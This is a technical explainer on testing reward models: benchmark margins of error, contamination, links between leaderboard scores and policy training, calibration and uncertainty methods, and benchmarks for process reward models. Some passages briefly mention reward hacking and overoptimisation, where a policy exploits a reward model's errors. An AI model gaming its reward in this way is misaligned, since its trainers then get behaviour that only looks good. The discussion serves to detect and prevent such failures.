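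The overall average is more precise. For a model with INF-ORM's domain scores, its margin of error is about 2.2 points, which is larger than the 1.9 points separating the first eight models in June 2025 and the 1.5 points between 85.0 and 86.5 among the later ones. About 85% of the average's variance comes from the three smallest domains, which contain 24% of the prompts. Adding a few hundred questions to those domains would therefore reduce the margin much more than adding them to Focus or Safety.

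A paired comparison could detect smaller differences, but it requires results item by item, and a table of averages doesn't provide them.

### Averages that hide the domain someone needs

Claude Opus 4 and INF-ORM both averaged 76.5 in June 2025. Claude scored 82.7 in Factuality and 89.5 in Safety, while INF-ORM scored 74.1 and 96.4. Despite the tie on the leaderboard, someone choosing a reward model for a medical assistant might reasonably prefer Claude, while someone choosing one to train refusals might prefer INF-ORM.

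A benchmark may cover too little of even the relevant domain to show which reward model is better there. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored 84.1 on RewardBench 2, while Qwen3.5-27B with an ordinary prompt scored 81.1. Chen and colleagues also compared the two on IF-RewardBench, which tests whether a model can rank responses by how closely they follow instructions. Skywork's Kendall correlation was 0.133 and Qwen's was 0.411. Without ties, these correlations would mean that Skywork ordered 57% of pairs correctly and Qwen 71%.

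### Familiar prompts and tuning to the test

Most older benchmarks, including RewardBench and RM-Bench, took prompts from tests that developers also use to evaluate trained policies. If a reward model's base model has memorised the answers to some maths problems, the reward model will do well on a benchmark that contains those problems and also pick good answers to them in best-of-N. The benchmark will then seem to predict performance better than it would on new problems. To avoid this, Ai2 checked the new prompts in RewardBench 2 against twenty common tests and found no overlap. But RewardBench 2 is now public, so later models may have been trained on its questions.

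A reward model's preference data can also overlap with a benchmark. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) acknowledged contaminated prompts in its training data and released a cleaned version. Scores rose in most categories after retraining on the cleaned data, so the overlap had not clearly inflated the original scores. On RewardBench 2, the two retrained models scored 0.5 and 1.4 points lower than the originals, which is within the sampling error. Contamination appears to have had little effect here, but retraining was needed to find that out.

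Tuning to a benchmark can raise scores on it without any copying. Liu and colleagues compared 31 leading open reward models and found that raising a RewardBench score from about 80 to over 90 brought no consistent gain on newer benchmarks. Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data, so the 20 high scores were far from independent evidence that a method worked.

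Developers now tune to RewardBench 2 as well. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) developed its evaluation instructions on 100 questions from each of five domains and tested them on the remaining questions. This split prevents memorisation of the test questions, but both sets were built the same way, so the instructions may exploit quirks of the construction. Lail and Markham fixed their hints before collecting any data, which is better practice. However, their judge received a hint matched to each question's domain, and in ordinary use it would have to work out the type of request first.

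### Wrong answers that are too easy to spot, and wrong labels

Some ways of producing a benchmark's wrong answers can make them easier to spot. For the Factuality domain, Ai2 used both natural mistakes and mistakes that models were instructed to make, and found that reward models were better at spotting the instructed ones. A little over half of the questions use instructed mistakes, so the score probably overstates how well a reward model catches ordinary hallucinations. The ranking is likely to be less affected, because scores on versions of the domain built in different ways correlated above 0.85.

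Ma and colleagues tested whether simple classifiers could identify the preferred responses in Personalized RewardBench from style alone. The best classifier was right 65.0% of the time, using only the frequencies of common words such as "the" and "of". They take this as evidence against stylistic shortcuts, but several of the reward models they tested scored less than 65% in the same domain. Their paraphrasing test is more convincing. After another model reworded every response, the accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 points.

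Labels can be wrong too. In Factuality, GPT-4o and Claude disagreed on about 30% of the candidate questions, and Ai2 discarded those, but mistakes that both models made remain in the labels. When Ai2 later tested GPT-4o as a judge, it scored only 56.8% on Factuality, even though it had helped set the labels. Its verdicts presumably changed because the question was asked differently, which suggests that a single AI verdict is an unreliable standard.

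Some reward models may also score higher because their training data and the benchmark share a labeller. With the same base model, reward models trained on the Tulu preference data scored 74.3% on Factuality, while those trained on the Skywork data scored 62.9%. Ai2 concludes that the Tulu data is better for this skill. But GPT-4o had also labelled the Tulu data, so the models trained on it may partly have learned to predict GPT-4o's accuracy labels.

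### Responses from other models

Twenty models from 2024 or earlier wrote most of the responses in RewardBench 2. A policy trained today will make fewer of their mistakes and some new ones. In the Safety subset, most recent models already refused correctly, so Ai2 had to get wrong responses from weaker models or by telling models to misbehave. A score of 95% on Safety therefore shows that a reward model penalises fairly blatant compliance, but it is weaker evidence of how the reward model scores borderline answers from a capable policy.

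Reward models are also slightly biased towards text from their own model family. Ai2 compared how they ranked eight language models' responses to 977 prompts. Reward models built on Tulu, Llama or Qwen each ranked responses from their own family higher than the other groups did. Mixing responses from many sources keeps this bias from distorting the leaderboard too much, but a developer's policy is a single source, so the bias can return when the reward model scores that policy's responses.

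### Does a high score lead to a better policy?

Ai2 used each of 113 reward models for best-of-16 selection on seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the results. One policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, wrote all the responses. Ai2 had tried stronger policies, but so many of their 16 responses were correct that the choice of reward model made little difference. The correlation therefore applies to a policy whose responses vary a lot in quality.

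They also trained the same policy by PPO with 17 reward models. As mentioned earlier, quite different benchmark scores led to similar policies, while mismatched reward models did much worse. These are five of the runs, each with its average over the test tasks (the untrained policy scored 54.1 on the tasks used for PPO):

| Reward model built on | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
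|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Skywork and Tulu | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork and Tulu | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score barely improved the policy under PPO, while one that scored 23 points lower improved it by about 6 points. Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between benchmark scores and PPO results, calculated from the published scores, is 0.72. Without the three weakest reward models, it falls to −0.72. Among the remaining 14, the correlation between benchmark scores and best-of-16 results is still 0.66.

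The figure is negative because the mismatched reward models Ai2 chose happened to score well on the benchmark, so it doesn't mean that a higher score harms training. Among the nine well-matched reward models that scored at least 49.8, the PPO results differed by only 1.2 points, so the benchmark could hardly have predicted their order. Shang and colleagues also found weak or negative correlations, using another training method and other policies.

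Ai2 describes the mismatch as one of model lineage, but Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B SFT come from the same base model and differ only in later training. The experiment didn't include reward models from unrelated families such as Qwen, because a different tokeniser (the component that splits text into tokens) would have complicated the training. The loss persisted with a weaker KL penalty, but the evidence comes from only three Llama-based reward models and one policy.

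Ma and colleagues claim that Personalized RewardBench is a much better guide to downstream results, but they tested this on only six reward models. They used each reward model for best-of-16 sampling and PPO with a small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and had a larger model check the responses against each user's criteria. The Spearman correlation with benchmark accuracy was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. Neither is statistically significant, since with six models the correlation would have to reach about 0.89.

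The reported values of NDCG, a ranking measure, were 0.92 and 0.93. This version of NDCG gives most of its weight to the model in first place, so a ranking with the right winner and the other five models in reverse order would still score 0.90. The benchmark identified the best reward model, internlm2-7b-reward, which a random ranking would do one time in six. It put internlm2-1_8b-reward last, with accuracy close to chance in one domain, although that model came second in both downstream tests.

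The correlations are higher than those of two older personalised benchmarks, which were between 0.03 and 0.14. Ma and colleagues argue that their rankings are robust because each accuracy rests on roughly a thousand pairs per domain. That makes each accuracy fairly precise, but six reward models is still a small sample. The PPO runs also had no KL penalty, and some policies ended up far worse than the untrained policy in at least one domain.

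### Using a leaderboard as a first filter

Leaderboards are still worth consulting because running PPO with each reward model takes so much computation. Ai2 evaluated about 160 reward models on RewardBench 2 in roughly 30 GPU-hours, while each PPO run used 16 GPUs for two days, or 768 GPU-hours. A shared set of questions also lets readers compare reward models from different developers, provided they follow the same protocol. Very low scores are informative too, since the three well-matched reward models that scored below 45 gave PPO results of 56.4, 54.2 and 38.0, all worse than the other nine.

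In VentureBeat's *Your AI models are failing in production*, Nathan Lambert, who helped build the benchmark, recommends it for choosing a model by domain for best-of-N or for filtering data. For PPO, Ai2 advises developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself. A sensible procedure follows from this:

1. Pick the domains that match the intended use, and ignore the overall average. For a writing assistant, the Math score is mostly a distraction.
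2. Check how each score was obtained. Exclude figures that omit domains, use extra material or average many ratings, unless the reward model will be used in the same way.
3. Calculate a margin of error for each relevant domain. Drop the models that are clearly behind, and treat the rest as tied.
4. Look at a second benchmark built differently. The hard items in RM-Bench are useful for detecting a preference for elaborate style.
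5. Read the model cards for base models and training data. If several candidates are near copies, keep one or two. For PPO, prefer a reward model built on the policy's own starting model and trained on similar prompts, or train one using the best candidate's recipe.
6. Test three to five survivors on labelled responses from the policy itself, and let those results decide which ones go on to a training run.

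## Checking whether a reward model's confidence can be trusted

Accuracy depends only on which of two responses scores higher, but under the Bradley–Terry model the size of the gap also gives the probability that people prefer the higher-scoring one. For a gap of 2, that probability is 88%. If people choose the higher-scoring response in only 70% of such pairs, the reward model is overconfident, even though its ranking may be right.

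*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), an early research plan for learned rewards, gives two uses for good uncertainty estimates. Developers can label the most informative comparisons first, and a system can defer to a person or act cautiously when uncertainty is high. One cautious method subtracts the uncertainty from each score. Suppose response A scores 3.0 with an uncertainty of 1.5, and B scores 2.5 with an uncertainty of 0.2. Training on the plain scores favours A, but subtracting the uncertainty leaves A with 1.5 and B with 2.3, so training favours B. If A's stated uncertainty were only 0.1, A would keep a score of 2.9 and still be favoured, even if its original score were badly wrong. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) points out that caution only helps if the stated uncertainty tracks the gaps in what the reward model has learned.

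### Measuring calibration

A reward model is calibrated if the responses it gives an 80% chance of winning do win 80% of the time. A single comparison can't show this, so evaluators sort comparisons into bins by stated confidence. A reliability diagram plots the share of correct choices in each bin against the average confidence there. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points lie below it. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of comparisons in each bin:

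$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\big|$$

Suppose a reward model's confidence is 90% on each of 100 comparisons, of which it gets 75 right, and 60% on each of another 100, of which it gets 60 right. Its ECE is $0.5 \times 0.15 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.075$. With so few comparisons, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.03 by chance.

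A low ECE doesn't make the confidence useful. If the same model assigned 67.5% confidence, its average accuracy, to every comparison, its ECE would be 0, but nobody could use its confidence to decide which comparisons to send to a person. Errors can also cancel within a bin. A model that assigns 80% confidence on both coding and poetry, but is right 95% of the time on coding and 65% on poetry, looks calibrated if the two are equally common.

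The Brier score is harder to game. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the choice was right, 0 if it was wrong), so lower is better. The original model scores 0.225 and the constant 67.5% scores 0.219. A model that stated 75% and 60% for the two groups would score 0.214, because its probabilities are calibrated and also separate easier comparisons from harder ones. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trained AI judges to match the distribution of human preferences and found that the Brier score worked better as a reward than a logarithmic score, probably because the logarithm punishes confident mistakes so heavily that training becomes unstable.

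Preference datasets often list the preferred response first, which can ruin the calculation. If an evaluator bins the probability that the first response wins, the observed frequency is 100% in every bin. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of ways to estimate reward uncertainty, avoids this by including every pair in both orders. (A model that gives all responses the same score then has an ECE of 0, since it states 50% each time and is right half the time.)

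Rescaling the scores can fix some overconfidence. In the example, 90% corresponds to a score gap of 2.2 and 75% to a gap of 1.1, so halving every score would correct the first group. It would also lower the stated 60% to 55%, leaving an ECE of 0.025. The ranking would stay the same, but RLHF would produce the same policy only if the KL penalty were also halved.

### Disagreement and lack of data

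A reward model's predictions can be uncertain because annotators often disagree or because the model was trained on too little relevant data. Researchers call the first aleatoric uncertainty and the second epistemic uncertainty. More labels reduce only epistemic uncertainty, so the difference matters when choosing what to label.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that a single Bradley–Terry score can express only one kind of uncertainty, disagreement between people, and only through a smaller gap between the scores of two responses. A gap of 0 could mean that the responses are equally good or that people are split between strong opposite preferences. Developers lose even this information if they reduce several votes to one winner, because a 51% majority and a 99% majority then produce the same label. When a response is unlike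 anything in the training data, the network still outputs an ordinary number, with no sign that it is a guess.

Several plausible reward models can separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose two models both give response A a 50% chance of winning. They agree that people are split, so another label would teach them little. If one gives 95% and the other 5%, the average is still 50%, but a label would show which model is closer to the truth. The usual measure is the expected information gain:

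$$I = H(\bar p) - \overline{H(p)}$$

$H$ is the entropy of the predicted choice, and a bar denotes an average over the models. The gain is 0 bits in the first case and about 0.71 bits in the second.

Another approach gives each response a mean reward $r$ and a standard deviation $s$, which represents disagreement. With normal distributions, the probability that A wins is

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

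where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a difference in means of 1 and standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.8, this is 84%. Doubling all the means and standard deviations still gives 84%, so comparisons can't determine the scale of the uncertainty. Fang and colleagues prove that two coarse quality labels per response are enough to fix it. If a response has an 84% chance of exceeding a threshold of 0 and a 16% chance of exceeding a threshold of 2, its mean and standard deviation must both be about 1. In their experiments, though, these labels came from other reward models or AI judges, so the recovered scale depends on those models' judgements.

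### Ensembles and other methods

| Method | Where the uncertainty comes from | Version in *RewardUQ* |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of heads | Spread among small networks that share one language model's features | 20 heads |
| Low-rank (LoRA) ensemble | Spread among sets of small trainable additions to the language model | 8 sets |
| Dropout | Spread among scores computed with random parts of the network switched off | 20 random samples, with the reward inferred from a DPO policy |
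| Bayesian last layer | A probability distribution over the weights of the final layer | One linear layer |

A Bayesian last layer assigns more uncertainty to features that rarely differed between the two responses in a training pair. With the simplest settings, a feature that differed by 1 unit in 99 pairs has an uncertainty of 0.1, while one that never differed has an uncertainty of 1. The method requires only one pass through the language model, but it treats the model's features as given. If they miss something important, the uncertainty estimate won't reflect that. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) combines a Bayesian last layer with random latent factors that represent ambiguity in people's preferences.

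The spread of scores across an ensemble can overstate how much its members disagree about which response is better. If one member scores two responses 1 and 0, and another scores them 6 and 5, both give the first response a 73% chance of winning. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, trace this to Bradley–Terry training, which depends only on score differences and so allows each member to add any constant to its scores for a prompt. An evaluator should therefore measure how much the difference between the two scores varies across members, or at least train the members to keep their scores centred on zero, as *RewardUQ* does.

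An ensemble's members can also be too similar to disagree when they should. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) fine-tuned every member from the same language model, giving each a new final layer and a different random half of the comparisons. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated. To test whether members disagreed more where the ensemble's error was larger, they used labels generated by another reward model, so they knew the true probabilities. The correlation between disagreement and error was at most 0.36. When they used the ensemble to choose 4,096 comparisons from about 93,000 human-labelled ones, the resulting reward models were no more accurate than with a random choice. An ensemble can therefore be well calibrated overall while its disagreement is a poor guide to where it is wrong or which comparisons would improve it.

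Choosing which comparisons to label has worked better in control tasks, where reward networks are usually small and trained from scratch. Gleave and Irving note that a similar method helped Christiano and colleagues in about three quarters of their tasks. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, track uncertainty along a few directions in the network's parameters and update their estimate after every answer. On simulated control benchmarks, their method matched or beat four others, including ensembles and dropout, on calibration and the number of labels needed. The idea is still used for language models, for example in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which guides data collection with upper bounds on the probability that one response beats another.

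### What mattered in RewardUQ

*RewardUQ* trained the four kinds of model in the table on three preference datasets and evaluated them on RewardBench. Each model gives a reward and an uncertainty, from which the researchers calculate a lower and an upper bound on the probability that a response wins. Their expected bound calibration error counts only violations:

$$\text{EBCE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\max\big(\text{lower bound}_m - \text{frequency}_m,\ 0\big)$$

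If the lower bounds in a bin average 70% and the responses win 65% of the time, that bin contributes 0.05 times its share of the predictions. If they win 75% of the time, it contributes nothing. (Including both orders makes the result for upper bounds identical.) A model could get a perfect EBCE by always giving bounds of 0% and 100%, so the researchers also use a ranking score:

$$\frac{CT}{T + 0.2F} - \frac{CF}{F + 0.2T}$$

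$T$ and $F$ are the numbers of right and wrong choices. $CT$ and $CF$ are the numbers of right and wrong choices where the model was confident, meaning its reward intervals for the two responses didn't overlap. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 comparisons right, and is confident on 500 of the right choices and 50 of the wrong ones. It scores 0.46, compared with 0.40 if it were confident about everything.

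The starting model and its size mattered most, and no method was best in every setting. Starting from a model already trained as a reward model gave higher scores than starting from a general one, especially for methods that keep the language model frozen. The Bayesian last layer did best in most settings, but the ensemble of heads did better on the UltraFeedback dataset. Gains shrank as models got larger, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. ECE mostly stayed below 0.10 and EBCE below 0.04, but the ensemble's bounds were much less reliable when it started from a general model with 32 billion parameters.

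These results are a reason to focus on the choice of starting model before the choice of uncertainty method. They don't show that any method prevents overoptimisation, because the study included no reinforcement learning. The bounds also don't correspond to a fixed coverage level such as 95%. The researchers set them at 2 standard deviations for the ensemble of heads and for dropout, but at 0.5 for the Bayesian layer.

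### Confidence in ratings and rankings

A reward model can also output a distribution over ratings. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses a language model's probabilities for the digits 1 to 9 as this distribution, and trains the model so that the preferred response is likely to get the higher rating. A variant called region flooding also uses quality labels to push bad responses towards ratings of 1–3, normal ones towards 4–6 and good ones towards 7–9. On RewardBench, expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.267 for the original Qwen-2.5-32B, 0.106 after ordinal training and 0.052 with region flooding.

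The researchers calculated ECE on the same three quality levels that region flooding trains the model on, so the large gain may partly reflect that training. With region flooding, the model's accuracy on RewardBench's pairs was 88.9%, against 91.3% with ordinal training alone. The calibration test also had no Bradley–Terry model for comparison, so it doesn't show that ratings give better-calibrated preferences than ordinary scores.

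Best-of-N picks the best of many responses, so calibration on pairs may not be enough. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) prove in *Calibrated Preference Learning* that a model can be calibrated on every pair without being calibrated on full rankings or on which item comes first. Suppose half of all people rank three responses A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. Every pair splits 50/50, so a reward model that scores all three equally is perfectly calibrated on pairs. The Plackett–Luce model, the standard extension of Bradley–Terry to longer lists, then gives each response a one-in-three chance of being ranked first, although nobody ranks B first.

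Thies and colleagues also measured calibration on RewardBench 2's best-of-four questions. Better-calibrated models tended to rank higher on the leaderboard. This link was strongest in Focus and Safety and weakest in Math and Precise instruction following, perhaps because a small slip there can make an answer wrong. The benchmark's labels may also explain part of the overall link. Each question has only one answer marked as right, so a model that reproduces human disagreement, assigning 60% where people split 60/40, would look underconfident.

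### Responses unlike the training data

Optimisation changes the responses a reward model has to score, so calibration on ordinary held-out pairs may not last. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, tested one small reward model for English summaries by translating the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German:

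| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 0.145 |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 0.108 |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 0.200 |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 0.198 |

Unfamiliar responses hurt the reward model more than unfamiliar prompts did. The researchers then corrupted random words to vary how unfamiliar the text was. With mildly corrupted responses, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model became overconfident. With heavily corrupted responses, confidence fell too and calibration became excellent. This good calibration is only weakly reassuring, because when both responses are nearly random words, neither may be better. A trained policy usually writes fluent text, so the overconfidence under mild corruption is probably the more relevant result. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) reports that models that grade reasoning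 steps also overestimate the chance of success, more so for weaker policies and harder problems.

LeVine and colleagues also tried to detect unfamiliar pairs from the scores alone, treating high scores as a sign of familiarity. Given one pair with translated responses and one English pair, the detector would identify the translated pair about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But it is a poor choice for catching overoptimisation, because an overrated response has a high score and so would look familiar.

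Xu and colleagues instead measure how far a pair's internal features are from those of the training pairs, and divide the score gap by a factor that grows with this distance. For example, a factor of 2 reduces a score gap of 2 to 1, which lowers the stated probability that the higher-scoring response is better from 88% to 73%. Uncertainty was higher on RewardBench and RM-Bench than on the training dataset, and the reward model was wrong more often on the more uncertain pairs. Sending those pairs to a stronger AI judge improved accuracy and the trained policy more than sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

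A small score gap is a weaker signal that a prompt needs extra checking, since the responses may just be equally good. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), choosing prompts for extra checking by score gap captured 5% of the possible gain, while asking the judge for a 95% interval and choosing by its width captured 26%.

The reward models in an ensemble may also start to disagree as the policy changes. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that reward models with similar performance on their training distribution can score new responses very differently, which also makes disagreement useful for finding overrated outputs. But models that learned the same mistake will agree on it, so agreement can't replace new labels.

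An evaluator can also test calibration with the labelled pairs used to test accuracy on the starting policy, on best-of-N samples and after a short training run. Each batch needs its own reliability diagram, because pooling can hide overconfidence in the later ones. If the evaluator rescales the scores, they should fit the scaling constant on the ordinary held-out pairs and keep it fixed for the later batches, because refitting it will hide the change in calibration.

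For a separate uncertainty estimate, the evaluator can sort each batch by uncertainty and compare the error rates of the top and bottom fifths. If the rates are about the same, routing by uncertainty will do no better than choosing at random. The evaluator should use most of the labels on pairs with high stated confidence, since overconfidence does the most harm there. With 100 such pairs and a true accuracy of 80%, the margin of error is about 8 points, which is just small enough to distinguish 80% from a stated 90%.

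## Testing reward models that grade individual reasoning steps

A solution can reach the right answer through a wrong argument, and a single score for the whole response may not reveal this. A process reward model scores each step of the reasoning. Developers use these scores to choose among finished solutions, to drop unpromising partial solutions during a search, or to reward a policy during training. Testing such a model is complicated because a high score for a step can mean two different things.

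### Correct so far, or likely to succeed

A step's score may be the probability that the step is correct, given the problem and the earlier steps, or the probability that a solution continued from that point will end in the right answer. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) use the first meaning in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* and note that other researchers use the second.

Suppose a problem asks for 16/64 as a percentage. In step 1, the solver strikes out the 6 in 16 and the 6 in 64, leaving 1/4. In step 2, the solver converts this to 25%. The answer is right, but step 1 is wrong, since the same method would wrongly turn 13/34 into 1/4. Step 1 should score near 0 for correctness and near 1 for the chance of reaching the right answer. These scores can be reversed for a sound first step on an olympiad problem that the policy can't finish.

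The two main kinds of training labels differ in the same way. For PRM800K, people marked about 800,000 steps of mathematical reasoning as good, neutral or bad, and stopped at the first error. For Math-Shepherd, researchers cut each solution off after each step, had a language model write several continuations, and labelled the step by how many reached the right answer. In the 16/64 example, nearly all continuations would succeed, so the wrong step would be rated highly. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (Pisano and Navigli, 2026) describes such labels as measuring a step's utility rather than its correctness. It also notes that PRM800K's annotators qualified by agreeing with reference labels more than 75% of the time, so human labels contain mistakes too.

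Labels from continuations are also noisy. If the true chance of success is 50%, the share of successes among 16 continuations has a standard deviation of 12.5 percentage points. The true chance also depends on which model writes the continuations, and a process reward model's input usually doesn't identify that model.

### ProcessBench

ProcessBench tests the first meaning. It contains about 3,400 step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, from school to olympiad level, in which experts marked the earliest wrong step or declared that there was none. The model under test must do the same. If it outputs scores, the evaluator sets a threshold and takes the first step scoring below it as the model's answer. Stopping at the first error avoids deciding whether a valid deduction from a false result counts as correct.

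If $a$ is the share of faulty solutions in which the model finds the exact step, and $b$ the share of sound solutions in which it flags nothing, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on faulty solutions and its accuracy on sound ones. A model that gets 40% of the faulty solutions and 90% of the sound ones right scores $0.72/1.3$, or 55.4%. A model that never flags an error gets every sound solution right but scores 0, whereas a plain average would give it 50%. The overall result is the average F1 over four sets of problems.

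The more steps a sound solution has, the more likely a reward model is to wrongly flag at least one of them. If a model wrongly flags each sound step with 5% probability, independently of the others, it passes 70% of sound seven-step solutions but only 49% of sound fourteen-step solutions. Solutions in ProcessBench average about seven steps.

Two models with the same F1 score can differ in how often they miss errors and how often they reject sound solutions, so a report should also give $a$ and $b$. Pisano and Navigli trained a model on PRM800K and compared it with an existing one that had the same base model and training data. On Omni-MATH, the hardest set, the new model found 49.7% of first errors, compared with 29.8% for the existing one, but passed 57.3% of sound solutions, compared with 86.1%. The new model had the higher F1, 53.2 against 44.3, but someone who wants few false alarms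 would prefer the older one.

### Which training labels lead

The same study shows how much the labels matter. These six models all come from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct:

| Source of labels | ProcessBench F1 | First errors found, Omni-MATH | Sound solutions passed, Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations (Math-Shepherd) | 30.4 | 4.0% | 96.7% |
| Continuations, plus planning puzzles | 44.0 | 13.6% | 79.7% |
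| People (PRM800K) | 60.6 | 49.7% | 57.3% |
| People, plus planning puzzles | 62.9 | 50.6% | 52.7% |
| Continuations checked by an AI judge | 73.5 | 55.2% | 83.0% |
| Continuations checked by an AI judge, plus planning puzzles | 73.6 | 57.6% | 78.8% |

The model trained on unchecked continuations rarely found an error, probably because many wrong steps in its training data had led to right answers. The checked labels come from a large private dataset, whose size may explain part of their lead. In the planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks, a program works out the best plan and grades each move exactly, from 0 for an impossible move to 1 for an optimal one. Adding about a million of these graded moves helped the weakest model most and the strongest hardly at all.

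Larger models do somewhat better. In *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scores 78.3, the highest of the 13 process reward models tested. A 14-billion-parameter model scores 75.8 in *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026). It was trained first on deliberately inserted errors that a larger model had explained, then on hard cases from PRM800K.

General language models score even higher when prompted to find the first error. Sun and colleagues measured 84.4 for Gemini-3.8-flash, 81.0 for DeepSeek-v3.2 and 80.1 for GPT-5.5, all with extended reasoning switched on. The GPRM paper lists a higher score, 87.9, for o1-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, so differences in prompts and settings may affect these figures.

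General models also have an advantage because they read the whole solution, while most process reward models see only the steps up to the one they are scoring. GPRM also reads the later steps, and without them the ProcessBench score of its 4-billion-parameter version (before the final training stage) fell from 72.3 to 56.3. During a search, the later steps don't exist yet, so GPRM has to complete every candidate before scoring it, which took 72% more tokens.

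### What PRMBench adds

PRMBench tests whether reward models can detect particular kinds of error. It has about 6,200 cases, containing 83,000 steps in total. Language models inserted the errors into solutions from PRM800K, and people checked the results. The categories fall into three groups: simplicity (redundant steps and circular arguments), soundness (such as false statements and contradictions) and sensitivity (such as missing conditions and misleading details).

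The overall score is the average of an F1 for correct reasoning and an F1 for errors, so it is not on the same scale as ProcessBench scores. If 15% of steps are wrong, a model that labels every step as correct gets 92 for correct reasoning and 0 for errors, an average of 46. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B's score of 65.5 is the average of 91.5 for correct reasoning and only 39.4 for errors.

GPRM-14B scores 74.6 overall, with 67.2 for simplicity, 77.6 for soundness and 80.2 for sensitivity. A category in which almost every model scores above 90 inflates the sensitivity score, which would otherwise be 70.6.

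Pisano and Navigli exclude models trained on PRM800K from this test because those models may have seen the original solutions. The overlap seems to matter little for GPRM, since its smaller version scored 72.9 before training on PRM800K and 73.9 afterwards.

### Science, logic and tool use

LSR-Ben applies the ProcessBench procedure to 3,595 solutions in four sciences and five kinds of logical reasoning. Three annotators labelled each solution and discussed their disagreements. Sun and colleagues discarded about 15% of the solutions, mostly because the annotators reached no majority or found no error in a solution with a wrong answer. The remaining solutions are therefore probably more clear-cut than ordinary ones.

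The table shows results without extended reasoning. The last two columns, which cover only faulty solutions, show how often a model flagged a step before the real error and how often it reached the error but missed it.

| Model | ProcessBench | LSR-Ben | Flagged too early | Missed the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-flash | 83.4 | 63.8 | 24.3% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 79.8 | 55.4 | 26.0% | 28.0% |
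| GPT-5.5 | 72.7 | 50.1 | 41.7% | 18.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.4 | 16.6% | 56.7% |
| VersaPRM (8B) | 51.5 | 34.1 | 19.6% | 54.4% |
| Universal-PRM-7B | 77.8 | 28.7 | 34.4% | 41.2% |

The process reward models (the last three rows) mostly miss errors, while GPT-5.5 more often marks sound steps as wrong. A good score in mathematics is also weak evidence of a good score in other subjects. VersaPRM, whose training data go beyond mathematics, scores far below Universal-PRM on ProcessBench but above it here. Some of the general drop may be due to the length of these solutions, which average 13.7 steps.

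The steps of tool-using agents are also hard to grade, because a reasonable action can achieve nothing. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses three labels: +1 for a step that helps, −1 for a wrong or harmful one, and 0 for a reasonable step that makes little difference, such as opening a valid web address when the site is down. After an error, every step that depends on it also gets −1 until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to an unrelated part of the task.

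The benchmark has 1,000 runs with 8,509 labelled steps, from tasks such as web research and customer service. The best of 20 language models, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview with extended reasoning, labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but found the first error (or correctly reported none) in only 65.8% of runs. The strongest proprietary model and the strongest open one both gave the label +1 too often and had the most trouble with neutral steps.

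Annotators agreed on 89.1% of steps, but they had seen suggested labels from three AI models. A separate group labelled 100 runs without suggestions and matched the original labels on 84.1% of steps. Fan and colleagues conclude that the suggestions introduced little bias, though the lower figure could reflect some bias.

The share of correct steps in a run is also a poor measure of the agent's ability. Qwen3-4B completed the fewest tasks but had a relatively high share of correct steps, because it often stopped early, before making more mistakes.

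### Why best-of-N is a different test

Researchers often evaluate process reward models by best-of-N, counting how often the chosen solution has the right final answer. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) warns that this can favour models that score the final answer rather than the steps. In the 16/64 example, a model that rejects the false cancellation may lose a point, while one that only recognises 25% as a plausible answer gains it.

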